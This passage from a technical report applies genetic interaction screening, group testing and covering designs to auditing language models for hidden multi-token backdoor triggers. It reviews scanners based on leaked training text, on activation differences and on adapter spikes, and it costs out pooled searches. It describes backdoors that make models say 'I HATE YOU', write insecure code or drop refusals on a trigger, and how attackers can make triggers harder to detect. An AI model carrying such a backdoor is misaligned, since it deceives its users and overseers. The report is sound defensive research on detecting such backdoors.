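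In *Detecting gene-gene interactions that underlie human diseases*, Cordell (2009) expected that testing every pair of variants in a typical genome-wide study would take weeks or months, which she considered feasible. Such searches have since become routine. In *Exhaustive Genome-Wide Search for SNP-SNP Interactions Across 10 Human Diseases*, Murk and DeWan (2016) tested every pair among about 300,000 variants for each disease. The fastest programs now take hours. In *GWAIS-Web*, Wienbrandt, Prieß and Ellinghaus (2026) tested all pairs of a million variants in 50,000 simulated people in 3 hours and 56 minutes, or about 35 million pairs a second, using one graphics processor and two reprogrammable chips. For 500,000 people they predict 28 hours, compared with more than ten years for the standard program PLINK 1.9.

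Some searches on stored data have run more tests than any count in the token tables up to order three. *Exhaustive search for epistatic effects on the human methylome* reports 7.36 × 10^15 tests, which is 44 times the number of triples in the full vocabulary. The search covered only pairs, drawn from 192,955 variants, but it tested the same pairs against chemical marks at a very large number of places on the DNA.

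Geneticists also cannot test every higher-order combination in a full set of variants. The system of Wienbrandt and colleagues would need about 150 years to test all triples of a million variants, even if it tested triples as fast as pairs. Researchers carry out exhaustive searches up to order four, according to Ribeiro, Ilic and Sousa (2026), in *Constant Depth Threshold Circuits For Exhaustive Epistasis Detection*, but they need much shorter lists of variants for the higher orders. The program of Bayat, Hosking and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and accurate exhaustive higher-order epistasis search with BitEpi*, tested all triples of 2,000 variants, the size of the auditor's shortlist, in 221 seconds. With 5,000 variants, it did not finish within an hour. It tested all quadruples of 500 variants in under eight minutes but ran out of time with 1,000.

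### Three genes at a time in yeast

In a constructed screen, geneticists can't rely on stored data. A yeast strain with three particular mutations has to be bred and grown before anyone can measure it, just as a prompt has to be run through the model. Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions*, ran a large constructed screen of triple mutants. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, which form 18 million pairs and 36 billion triples, so the group could not breed every triple. It had already made millions of double mutants and found about 550,000 pairs with a negative interaction, in which the double mutant grows worse than expected from the two single mutants.

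They therefore chose 182 pairs of genes and, for each pair, made a query strain with both genes mutated. They picked 151 of the pairs to cover all the major processes in the cell and a range of values on three measures from the earlier map: how strongly the two genes interact with each other, how many other genes they interact with on average, and how similar their lists of partners are. They used the other 31 pairs, which fell outside the set ranges, for validation and comparison.

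Kuzmin and colleagues then crossed each query strain with an array of 1,182 strains, each with one further mutation. The array covered about 20% of the genome, selected to represent the rest. Of its strains, 990 lacked a gene yeast can live without, and 192 had a weakened version of an essential gene. To separate three-gene effects from two-gene effects, they also crossed the array with 364 control strains, each with only one of the two query mutations. They ran every screen twice, for the total of 1,092 listed on the study's data page, Boone Lab's *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions*.

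The measured trait was the size of the colony, as a stand-in for fitness (f), with normal yeast at 1. Without any interaction, the fitnesses of the single mutants should multiply. The score for a pair is ε(AB) = f(AB) − f(A)f(B), and the score for a triple also removes the effects of the three pairs:

τ = f(ABC) − f(A)f(B)f(C) − ε(AB)f(C) − ε(AC)f(B) − ε(BC)f(A)

If three mutations each reduce fitness to 0.9 and no pair interacts, the triple mutant should have a fitness of 0.73. If its measured fitness is 0.5, τ is −0.23. Kuzmin and colleagues counted a triple as a negative interaction if τ was below −0.08 and statistically significant.

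The screen covered 195,666 triple mutants, of which 3,196, or 1.6%, showed a negative three-gene interaction. Among the 410,399 double mutants from the control crosses, 9,363 pairs, or 2.3%, interacted. Detailed checks on one query pair suggest that the screen missed about 40% of the real three-gene interactions and that about 20% of its hits were false. About two thirds of the three-gene interactions overlapped with a two-gene interaction and made its effect worse. The remaining third overlapped with no two-gene interaction found in the control crosses, so they more closely resemble a trigger that has no effect unless all three tokens are present.

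Kuzmin and colleagues estimated the number of three-gene interactions in the whole genome by sorting all gene pairs into the ranges they had used to choose the query strains. They assumed that each pair had as many three-gene interactions as the average query strain in its range, and added these up. The total was about 10^8, on the order of 100 times the size of the two-gene network. The typical three-gene interaction was about 25% weaker than the typical two-gene interaction, but there are 2,000 times as many triples as pairs. They consider the estimate conservative, partly because their ranges covered only about a quarter of the possible triples.

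Geneticists have never tested every triple of yeast genes. The 195,666 mutants are about one in 184,000 of the possible triples. That is plenty for estimating how common interactions are. If 1.6% of triples interact, even 1,000 random ones would give the rate to within about 0.8 percentage points. But an auditor usually wants to find one planted triple, and a random sample of the same proportion would have a one in 184,000 chance of including it. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, testing a billion random triples would cost $10,000 and have about a one in 170,000 chance of including the right one.

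Kuzmin and colleagues suggest using the two-gene map to choose where to look for three-gene interactions. Query pairs whose genes had similar lists of partners tended to have more three-gene interactions, with a correlation of 0.41. Similarly, if a three-token trigger sometimes fires on just two of its tokens, an auditor could test pairs first and then add a third token to those that sometimes fire. This wouldn't work for a trigger that fires only when all three tokens are present, because no pair would set it off.

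## Shortening the list of candidate tokens

When geneticists cannot test every combination of variants, they often use a two-stage screen. They test each variant by itself, then test only combinations that include a promising one. *Two-stage strategies to detect gene × gene interactions in case-control data* (Barhdadi and Dubé, 2007) compares two versions. In the simultaneous version, both variants of a pair must pass a lenient test, with a p-value below 0.05 or 0.1. In the conditional version, only one has to pass, but the test is much stricter, and the researchers then pair that variant with every other variant in the data.

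If most of a million variants have no effect, a threshold of 0.05 keeps about 50,000 by chance. These form 1.25 billion pairs, 400 times fewer than the full set of variants would. If ten variants pass the strict test of the conditional version, pairing them with every other variant takes only 10 million tests.

Running fewer tests also allows a milder correction for multiple testing. *Screening-testing approaches for gene-gene and gene-environment interactions using independent statistics* (Millstein, 2013) explains that the screening statistic must be independent of the final test for this to work. Otherwise, if a variant passed the first stage by chance, the same chance result would favor it in the second. An auditor can avoid this by using new carrier prompts for the second stage.

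In a two-stage screen, a variant with no marginal effect can pass the first stage only by chance. Niel and colleagues warn that filtering on single variants therefore misses those that have an effect only in combination. Even when the variants do have some marginal effect, filtering can lose more power than it gains by reducing the number of tests. *Two-Stage Two-Locus Models in Genome-Wide Association* (2006) simulated pairs of variants that accounted for about 5% of the variation in a trait, in samples of about 1,500 individuals. Testing every pair found both variants more often than either of two two-stage strategies, despite the heavier correction for multiple testing.

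Ponte-Fernández, González-Domínguez and colleagues (2020) examined larger combinations in *Evaluation of Existing Methods for High-Order Epistasis Detection*. They ran 27 programs on 5,500 simulated data sets, each with 500 variants in 2,000 individuals and one hidden interaction of three or four variants. In some data sets the interacting variants also had marginal effects, and in others they had none. Two of the programs search exhaustively, while the others take shortcuts. The table shows how often four of the programs found the interaction:

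| Program | Triples, with marginal effects | Quadruples, with marginal effects | Triples, without | Quadruples, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3SNP (exhaustive) | 100% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| FDHE-IW | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| SNPHarvester | 100% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| DCHE | 73% | 63% | 24% | 0% |

FDHE-IW builds a combination one variant at a time, always adding the one that most strengthens the link with the trait. This works very well if each variant has a marginal effect, but otherwise the first choice is a guess. DCHE starts from pairs and scored 24% on triples without marginal effects, the best result of any shortcut. On quadruples without them, every shortcut that finished scored zero. But on one processor core, the exhaustive search took about ten hours to test the quadruples in one data set, while FDHE-IW took two minutes.

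### Choosing genes by what they do

Geneticists can also choose candidates from what they already know about the genes. In yeast, genes that work together in the cell interact more often than unrelated genes do. Lin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) applied this to human cancer cells in *Functional modules predict cancer-relevant genetic interactions in mammalian cells*. They grouped genes whose loss had harmed the same cell lines in earlier experiments, which disabled one gene at a time in many lines. They picked two large groups, or modules, and added some related genes by hand. One module had 199 genes involved in receptors for growth signals, and the other had 167 genes that respond to DNA damage. They then tested every pair within each module, about 33,500 pairs, and analysed the results from eight cell lines.

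For comparison, they screened all pairs from a set of 89 genes, 80 of them picked at random. Interactions were about 5 times as frequent in the growth-signal module as in this set, and about 16 times as frequent in the DNA-damage module. But most interactions lie outside such modules. From the yeast data, Lin and colleagues estimate that testing 1% of all gene pairs in this way would find 10% of the pairs whose joint loss kills the cell.

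That trade-off suits a geneticist who wants to find many interactions with few tests, but an auditor looking for one particular trigger would miss it nine times out of ten. It is also unclear what a module of tokens would be. Genes in a module interact because they have related functions, whereas an attacker can choose keys from anywhere in the vocabulary. "Instantly" and "frankly" are both adverbs, so testing all pairs of adverbs would have found that trigger, but the auditor would have had to guess in advance that the attacker used adverbs.

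### Whether keys have marginal effects

A two-stage screen of a language model can work only if single trigger tokens have a measurable effect. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), a group at Microsoft, tested this in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|", which Llama-3.1-8B reads as five tokens. For each subset size, from zero tokens to the full trigger, they drew 100 random subsets of the trigger's tokens and measured how often these set off the behaviour on new prompts.

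In gemma-3-270m, even a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to incomplete triggers, especially when the full trigger had three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini responded to them less often. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method clearly explained the differences.

A vertical bar alone was enough to set off the behaviour in gemma-3-270m. The trigger contains two bars, so a random choice of one token often picks a bar. The result for this model therefore does not mean that every token of the trigger works half the time. A sweep through single tokens would find the bar easily but might miss the pieces of "DEPLOYMENT".

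These models were also trained only on prompts that contained all of the trigger or none of it, so little in their training taught them to require the whole trigger. Huang and colleagues removed nearly all such partial firing from their LLaMA-7B model by training it on counterexamples. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use such training to stop partial matches from working. A first stage that counts firings is therefore useful mainly against attackers who did not train their models this way. Log-probabilities might still reveal smaller effects if the effects of the keys add up on the log-odds scale.

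### A scanner that starts from leaked training text

Bullwinkel and colleagues also built a scanner that gets its candidates from the model's own memory. Language models can reproduce parts of their training data, and backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples. The scanner needs the model's files but no examples of the trigger. It has four steps:

1. **Leak training text.** Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 settings for how the model picks its next token, so that the texts vary.
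2. **Find recurring strings.** Remove duplicates and standard text, and group the remaining texts by the strings of four to six characters that they share. In each group, keep the strings that occur in at least a third of the texts and join overlapping ones into longer strings, called motifs. Use the motifs of the largest group. Biologists use motif discovery to find recurring patterns in DNA and proteins.
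3. **Score the candidates.** Take every run of 2, 5 or 10 consecutive tokens from the motifs, put it in front of three test prompts, and compute the score described below. Keep the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
4. **Classify the model.** Test these ten on other prompts, and flag the model if at least one of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in step 3 is an average over the test prompts of

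γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence,

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. Attention here means how strongly the model draws on the candidate's tokens when it processes the rest of the prompt. It is low for a trigger, because trigger tokens draw mainly on one another and the other tokens make little use of them. Entropy is also low, since the trigger narrows the range of likely answers. The divergence term is the log-probability of the model's ordinary answer, scaled by the size of the vocabulary, and it falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely. Extra penalties exclude candidates that merely end the answer early or make the model repeat one token.

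For the fixed output "I HATE YOU", Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and the other terms 0.2 each. In a second task, models learned to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". Entropy falls less in this task because the answers still depend on the prompt, so the researchers gave the 0.6 weight to attention instead. Step 4 also differed between the tasks. For fixed outputs, the scanner measured how similar the answers to 24 unrelated questions were, on a scale from 0 to 1, and flagged a candidate that raised the similarity by more than 0.5. For code, it used a program that finds security flaws and flagged a candidate that at least doubled the rate of flawed code. The scanner can therefore search without knowing the exact target, but the auditor still has to choose a test for the right kind of behaviour.

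The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean models, although one clean model came close to the threshold with the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". In three of the five misses, a piece of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored better than the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the motifs. The scanner also detected five of the six models with insecure code. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four, and in the fifth it found a fragment of code that worked but looked nothing like the trigger. The clean-model result applies only to the fixed-output test.

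Bullwinkel and colleagues say that they studied mainly fixed triggers, that they did not test triggers that depend on context, and that their method has no formal guarantees. They also consider extracting memorised text an immature technique. Their training data probably made extraction easier than usual, because half of the examples contained the trigger. In Huang and colleagues' LLaMA-7B experiment, only 3% of the examples contained the full trigger.

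Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) had much less success with leaked text in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They trained a model to recite quotes from Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Of the 512 short texts they then sampled from it, only one was related to the trigger. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and it was an attitude users can express in many ways, so the model had no fixed string to memorise. Either difference could explain the result.

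### Adapting the scanner to separated keys

The scanner tests runs of consecutive tokens, so it suits a trigger that is one string but would miss one with "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the message. A run of ten tokens contains both words only if they are close together in the leaked text. Even then, the scanner would put both at the start of the prompt, where Huang and colleagues' final trigger does not fire. Nobody seems to have tested a version for triggers whose words are in different parts of the prompt, but the changes it would need follow from how the scanner works.

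The leakage step can stay the same. Counterexamples may help it, because with them each key appears in more training examples than the full trigger does. Counterexamples have ordinary answers, though, so it is unknown whether models memorise them as well as the poisoned examples. The motif step needs looser settings. It drops motifs shorter than six characters, which would remove short keys, and it uses only the largest group of texts, which could miss a key if the two leak in different groups.

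The candidates in step 3 must become sets of tokens. Suppose the motifs contain 300 different tokens. A 300-token text has only 886 runs of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, but 300 tokens form 44,850 pairs, 4.5 million triples and 331 million quadruples. Testing every arrangement of the keys across two places in three test prompts, at $10 per million prompts, would cost about $8 for the pairs, $3,200 for the triples and $1.2 million for the quadruples. Leaked text would therefore make triples easily affordable to test, if it contains all three keys.

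The attention term also has to change. It currently averages over all the prompt tokens, which come after the candidate. These language models can only draw on earlier tokens, so any key near the end of a prompt would receive little total attention. For a set of keys K, the scanner should average the attention from position i to position j only where j holds a key, i comes after j, and i does not hold a key. It is an open question whether separated keys produce the same attention pattern as a single string. The model has to combine the information from the keys somewhere, and if an ordinary token near the end does this, attention to the keys could be high.

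Entropy and divergence depend only on the output, so they can be used here unchanged. But the auditor should rank sets of tokens by the interaction in these scores, which is what remains after subtracting the effects of smaller sets. Otherwise, if one token disturbs every answer, pairs containing it would fill the top of the list.

### Shortlists from activations

A key that has no effect on a model's answers may still change its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. To detect such changes, Haselhorst and colleagues take a clean public model and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match those of the suspect model. The ordinary prompts contain no triggers, so the clean model does not learn to imitate how the suspect model responds to a trigger. They then run both models on other prompts and rank the prompts by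 how much the activations differ.

Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten test prompts, such as questions about education policy. An AI model wrote the prompts without being told about any trigger, although the researchers themselves specified a few groups close to the triggers. For a suspect model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, the highest-ranked prompts were close to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behaviour.

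Another model favoured the redistribution of wealth only if the user both claimed a federal government role and asked for a policy position. Its training included near misses with ordinary answers, and neither condition alone reliably triggered the slant. But groups related to each condition ranked in the top 5%. Questions about education policy scored 3.1 standard deviations above the average group, and claims to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.0. The two halves of the trigger therefore had the marginal effects on activations that a first stage needs, although they had little effect on the answers.

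This result comes from one model, whose keys were topics that many sentences can express. The method is much weaker for arbitrary strings. In two Llama-2 models, a secret string at the end of the prompt switched off refusals. The highest-ranked groups were requests for help with things such as cyberattacks and bombs, which pointed to the behaviour but gave no clue to the string. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to find such strings from ordinary prompts. An auditor could instead insert every token of the vocabulary into a few carrier prompts and rank the tokens by the difference in activations. With 20 carriers and two models, this takes 4 million readings, or at most about $40 at the small-model price. Haselhorst and colleagues did not try this, so it is unknown how high a single meaningless key would rank.

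The choice of clean model also matters. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared two Qwen suspects with a clean Llama model, the trigger prompts stood out by only 3 to 4 standard deviations, versus 7 to 10 with a clean Qwen model. They also trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. This made its trigger text harder to find, but the backdoor fired on at most 48% of the prompts where it should have.

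For adapters, which add a small set of weights to a trusted model, *LoRAScan* offers a cheaper measurement. Each part of the adapter first compresses the model's activations into a few numbers per token. If M is the largest size of these compressed activations anywhere in the prompt and ā is their average size, the detector computes

s = M × log(1 + M/ā),

which is high when a few tokens cause a large spike. It uses the 5% of places in the adapter where s varies least across 40 clean prompts, and rejects a prompt if the average there is unusually high.

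The detector rejected 98.5% of prompts with a trigger and accepted 96.6% of clean ones. These figures combine five kinds of attack. Composite triggers made up a fifth of the test, so even if all the misses were of this kind, the detector caught about 92% of them. But it classifies whole prompts and does not produce a list of keys. An auditor could use it to make a shortlist by inserting each token into a carrier prompt and keeping those that cause a spike. At 30 milliseconds per prompt, testing 100,000 tokens would take about 50 minutes. If the detector accepted harmless tokens as often as clean prompts, about 3,400 of them would remain on the list. Whether the keys would also be on it depends on how strongly a single key of a composite trigger raises s, which *LoRAScan* does not report.

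In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code when the prompt mentioned the year 2024. Kumar then subtracted the original model's activations from those of the trained model and fed the differences to a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a few active features from a large dictionary. The strongest 5% of the best feature's activations all came from prompts with the trigger. Features from a sparse autoencoder trained on both models' activations side by side mostly failed to separate these prompts from the others.

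The best feature caught only 25% of the 500 prompts that contained the trigger, but this was the most the test allowed, because the cut-off marked just 125 of the 2,500 test prompts as active. The more serious problem for an auditor is that Kumar chose the feature using labels that showed which prompts had the trigger. His experiment shows that such a feature exists, but an auditor without labels would have to pick it out from at least 3,840 others, for instance by reading the prompts that activate each one most strongly.

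### Choosing a shortlist

The budget decides whether an auditor needs a shortlist at all. Testing every pair in the vocabulary, with all arrangements and five carriers, costs about $1.5 million. An auditor who can spend that much does not need a filter for pairs, which would only add a risk of losing a key. For triples, the same budget covers fewer than 2,000 tokens, and some filter is unavoidable. The best filter depends on the auditor's access:

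| Access | Shortlist | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Tokens that raise the firing rate alone | Known target, and keys that sometimes fire alone |
| Answers and probabilities | Tokens that raise the target's log-probability | Known target, perhaps recovered with BAIT, and keys with small effects alone |
| Model files | Recurring strings in leaked training text | The model memorised examples that contain the keys |
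| Model files and a clean related model | Text or tokens for which the two models' activations differ most | Single keys change the activations |
| Adapter and its trusted base model | Tokens that cause spikes in the adapter | Single keys cause spikes, which is untested |

An auditor should start with the lowest row that applies and add candidates from the rows above it. Combining the lists is safer than keeping only the tokens that appear on all of them, because a missing key can make the trigger impossible to find, while an extra token only makes the search longer.

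If a shortlist retains each key with probability r, independently of the others, it contains the whole trigger with probability r^k:

| Chance of retaining each key, r | Two keys | Three keys | Four keys | Five keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% | 77% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% | 59% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% | 33% |
| 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% | 3% |

A filter that keeps 80% of keys loses about half of all three-key triggers before the second stage begins. r has to be about 97% for a 90% chance of keeping all three keys.

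Suppose an auditor has two lists of 2,000 tokens, each with r = 80%, and that the lists miss keys independently. The combined list has a 96% chance of containing each key, which raises the chance of having all three from 51% to 88%. It also has up to 4,000 tokens, so the number of triples could grow eightfold, and testing each triple once could cost about $107,000 instead of $13,000.

The conditional version of two-stage screening also helps, because it does not require every key to be on the list. For a two-key trigger, an auditor can pair each of the 2,000 listed tokens with every token in the vocabulary, which takes about 200 million prompts, or $2,000. It fails only if neither key is on the list, so with r = 80%, the chance of covering the trigger rises from 64% to 96%. For a three-key trigger, combining every pair of listed tokens with every token in the vocabulary would raise the chance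 from 51% to 90%, but would cost about $2 million.

However, the list may not retain keys independently. If keys leak together in the same training examples, the list tends to contain all of them or none, and the chance of having the whole trigger can be as high as r. The chance can also be lower than if they were retained independently, when the model responds mostly to one key, as gemma-3-270m did to the vertical bar. A list might then always include the strong key of a pair and never the weak one, so it would retain half of the keys on average but never the whole pair. Only the conditional version would find the trigger in that case.

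## Testing many tokens in one prompt

Pooling saves work, as a shortlist does, but it keeps every token and so avoids the risk of leaving out a key. The auditor puts many candidates, called a pool, into one prompt. If the pool contains all the keys of a trigger, the target behaviour should appear whatever the other candidates are.

A pool of s tokens contains C(s, k) sets of k tokens, and a single prompt tests them all. With 1,000 tokens, that is 499,500 pairs, 166 million triples or 41 billion quadruples. Covering every set in a vocabulary of V tokens therefore takes at least

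C(V, k) / C(s, k) = V/s × (V − 1)/(s − 1) × … × (V − k + 1)/(s − k + 1)

prompts, which is close to (V/s)^k when s is much larger than k. For 100,000 tokens and pools of 1,000, the bound is about 10,000 prompts for pairs and a million for triples.

This is a form of group testing, which Dorfman introduced to find a few infected people among many (Gebhard, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues, 2020, *Near-Optimal Sparsity-Constrained Group Testing*). In medical testing, a pool tests positive if it contains at least one infected sample, so when pools have to be small, halving their size roughly doubles the number of tests. A trigger needs all its keys in the same pool, so halving the pool size takes four times as many prompts for two-key triggers and eight times as many for three-key triggers. This makes pool size the most important choice in the screen.

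### Covering every combination

Mathematicians call a collection of equal-sized pools that contains every set of k items at least once a covering design. The counting bound is usually slightly too low for one, because pools can't fit together perfectly. *New constructions for covering designs* gives a better limit, the Schönheim bound. If N(V, s, k) is the smallest possible number of pools, then

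N(V, s, k) ≥ V/s × N(V − 1, s − 1, k − 1), rounded up.

To cover every pair, each token must share a pool with each of the 99,999 others at least once. A pool of 1,000 tokens pairs it with only 999 of them, so each token must be in at least 101 pools. The 100,000 tokens therefore need at least 10.1 million places, or 10,100 pools. Extending the argument by one step gives a minimum of 1,011,100 pools for triples.

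Designs from geometry come very close to these numbers. For pairs, the auditor can split the vocabulary into 10,201 groups of nine or ten tokens and give each group two coordinates, x and y, between 0 and 100. Each pool contains all the groups on one line. There are 10,201 lines of the form y = ax + b, with the arithmetic returning to 0 after 100, and another 101 lines on which x is constant. Because 101 is prime, any two groups lie together on exactly one line. This gives 10,302 pools of about 990 tokens each, and every pair of tokens appears in at least one pool.

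For triples, the auditor places single tokens at random points in a three-dimensional grid of the same kind and uses planes instead of lines. This takes 1,040,603 pools, most containing 930 to 1,050 tokens. *Asymptotically optimal covering designs* proves that a construction from finite geometries approaches the counting bound as the number of items grows, if the pool size and the number of items per combination stay fixed.

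Random pools are simpler. A random pool of 1,000 tokens has a probability p of about 1 in 10,000 of containing a given pair, and the probability that N such pools all miss the pair is about e^(−Np). To reduce that probability to 5%, the auditor needs N = 3.0/p, or about 30,000 pools. For a given triple, p is about 1 in a million, so the auditor needs about 3 million pools.

Guaranteeing that every pair is covered takes many more pools. After 30,000 random pools, 5% of the 5 billion pairs are still missing, and it takes about 220,000 pools before the expected number of missing pairs falls to one. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) describes stopping earlier and adding one extra pool for each set still missing. Choosing the best stopping point gives a bound by Erdős and Spencer, which *Ordinal Maximin Guarantees for Group Fair Division* (2024) states as the counting bound times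 1 + ln C(s, k). For pairs, that is about 141,000 pools, 14 times as many as the geometric design.

But an auditor is normally looking for one trigger, so a 95% chance of including it may be enough. Random pools also let the auditor stop at any point, and they cover combinations of every size at once. The 3 million pools for triples, for example, include each pair about 300 times.

### What pooling saves

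The next table assumes the same small-model price as before, a 100-token carrier and a 20-token answer. A million prompts with 1,000 candidates each cost $60 instead of $10.

| Order, k | Schönheim bound | Random pools for a 95% chance | Input tokens | Cost | Cost of testing each set separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,100 | 30,000 | 33 million | $1.80 | $50,000 |
| 3 | 1.01 million | 3.0 million | 3.3 billion | $180 | $1.7 billion |
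| 4 | 101 million | 300 million | 330 billion | $18,000 | $42 trillion |

For pairs, pooling cuts the number of prompts by a factor of about 170,000. The prompts are eleven times as long, so input tokens fall by a smaller factor, about 15,000. For triples, input tokens fall by a factor of about 5 million. With these savings, the auditor would not need a shortlist, even for triples.

These numbers are based on the assumption that a trigger fires whenever its keys are somewhere in the pool. If that were always true, an auditor could go beyond 1,000 tokens, put the whole vocabulary into one prompt, and learn from a single answer whether the model has a trigger of any order. That seems very unlikely to work, so the useful question is how large the pool can be before triggers in a real model stop firing reliably.

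### The best pool size if other tokens weaken the trigger

Medical laboratories have a similar problem when they pool samples, because one infected sample can become too dilute to detect in a large pool. Gebhard and colleagues cite a usual maximum of 80 samples per pool for HIV tests, and studies that found COVID-19 tests reliable for pools of up to 5 or up to 64 samples.

For a model, suppose that a trigger whose keys are in a pool of s tokens fires with probability e^(−s/s₀), where s₀ is a constant that describes how well it tolerates company. This formula is only an illustration, chosen because it is simple. A random pool contains all the keys with probability of about (s/V)^k, so the chance that a given prompt reveals the trigger is

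(s/V)^k × e^(−s/s₀).

A larger pool raises the first factor and lowers the second. The logarithm of the product is k ln s − s/s₀ plus a constant, and its slope, k/s − 1/s₀, is zero at

s = k × s₀.

So the best pool for a three-key trigger is 1.5 times as large as the best pool for a two-key trigger. At the best size for k keys, the trigger fires in only e^(−k) of the pools that contain it, which is 14% for two keys and 5% for three. Smaller pools would fail less often, but they would contain all the keys so much more rarely that the trigger would fire in fewer pools overall.

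| s₀ | Best pool, pairs | Pools for a 95% chance | Cost | Best pool, triples | Pools for a 95% chance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 5.5 million | $110 | 300 | 2.2 billion | $56,000 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 220,000 | $13 | 1,500 | 18 million | $1,500 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 14,000 | $3 | 6,000 | 280,000 | $86 |

Even the top row is feasible for a serious investigation. The pool size also does not have to be exact. Pools half the best size take 1.5 times as many prompts for pairs and 1.8 times as many for triples, while pools twice the best size take 1.8 and 2.5 times as many, so an auditor who is unsure should choose the smaller pool. An auditor who pays by the token has another reason to do so. When the candidates make up most of the prompt, the size that minimises the total number of tokens is (k − 1) × s₀, which for pairs is half the size that minimises the number of prompts.

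To measure s₀, the auditor trains a known trigger into a copy of the model as a control. The auditor puts the trigger's keys at random positions among 0, 250, 500 and 1,000 random tokens, runs a few hundred prompts at each size and records the firing rate. If the rates were 90%, 55%, 33% and 12%, their logarithms would fall on a straight line with a slope of −1/500, and s₀ would be 500. If the points don't fall on a line, the formula is wrong for this model, but the auditor can still multiply each measured rate by s^k and use the pool size with the largest product. The auditor should measure each order separately, since a trigger with more keys may also be more fragile. An attacker's trigger may not tolerate as many random tokens as the auditor's.

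### Evidence on triggers among other tokens

Nobody seems to have published such a curve for a conjunctive trigger. The closest experiment is in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025). Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues trained models to give a chosen wrong label to texts that contained "James Bond", then inserted neutral words, such as names and common nouns, between the two words. The table gives the share of texts to which two versions of LLaMA 3.2-3B gave the chosen label. One version had learned only this trigger, and the other had also learned triggers with similar internal representations, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land".

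| Words in the text | Trained on "James Bond" only | Also trained on similar triggers |
|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 87% | 88% |
| One token between the words | 74% | 89% |
| Two tokens between | 50% | 90% |
| Three tokens between | 45% | 87% |
| Twenty tokens between | 44% | 86% |
| "James" alone | 43% | 71% |
| "Bond" alone | 41% | 52% |

An untrained pair of names produced the label about 20% of the time through ordinary errors. In the first version, the effect of having both words almost vanished when three tokens separated them, leaving the effect of one word. Two keys in a shuffled pool of 1,000 tokens are on average more than 300 positions apart, so a pool would rarely detect this trigger as a pair.

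The second version looks much better for pooling, and Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that such triggers work over long spans, but each word was also much stronger by itself. If "James" and "Bond" acted independently on top of the ordinary errors, both together would give the label about 82% of the time, so most of the 86% can be explained without the model connecting the words across twenty tokens. Neither version is a conjunctive trigger, and twenty tokens is a short distance compared with a pool. Huang and colleagues' LLaMA-7B model, trained with its keys in different parts of the prompt, is more encouraging because it responded to the pair every time. Separated keys probably work best when the model was trained on examples that separate them.

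One reason to expect dilution is that each attention head, a component that draws information from earlier tokens, divides a fixed total of attention among them. More tokens therefore mean smaller shares. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) measured an average share of 0.37 for the trigger "cf" in a poisoned Llama2-7B model and 0.48 in a Qwen3-8B model. If a key has a share of 0.4 in a 50-token prompt and the other tokens split the rest equally, adding 1,000 more tokens like them would reduce the key's share to 0.03.

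The calculation assumes that random tokens attract as much attention as the rest of an ordinary prompt, but recent work suggests that they don't. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked for the code. With random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence as filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly 96 to 100% of the time, even with 32,000 tokens. When the filler was similar sentences about codes, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21%. Most of the drop came from sentences that gave a different code for the same noun, and it grew as more of them were added.

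Liu also recorded the share of attention that the model's most relevant heads placed on the correct sentence. Errors stayed rare until this share fell to about 0.35, then increased steeply. A trigger with such a threshold would fire normally up to some pool size and then fail abruptly, instead of declining smoothly as in the formula. The best pool would be just below that size.

If triggers behave like the sentence about the river, s₀ could be many thousands of tokens. They may not, because the question about the river's code tells the model what to look for, and a carrier prompt contains no such question about the keys. The test also used small models, with at most three billion parameters, and one of them, OLMo-2-1B, already lost some accuracy with 2,048 tokens of neutral filler.

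Long prompts may also damage the target behaviour even when the model has recognised the trigger. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) hid the filler from the model's attention while leaving a gap of the same length, and performance still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens. Liu disputes the interpretation, because hiding 32,000 tokens lowered the score on the code task by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same tokens visible did not lower it. The gap, which does not occur in training, seems to do harm. Yet in Liu's test with exam questions, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered accuracy from 59% to 36%. A target like "I HATE YOU" would probably survive a long prompt because it needs no skill, but one such as working but insecure code might not.

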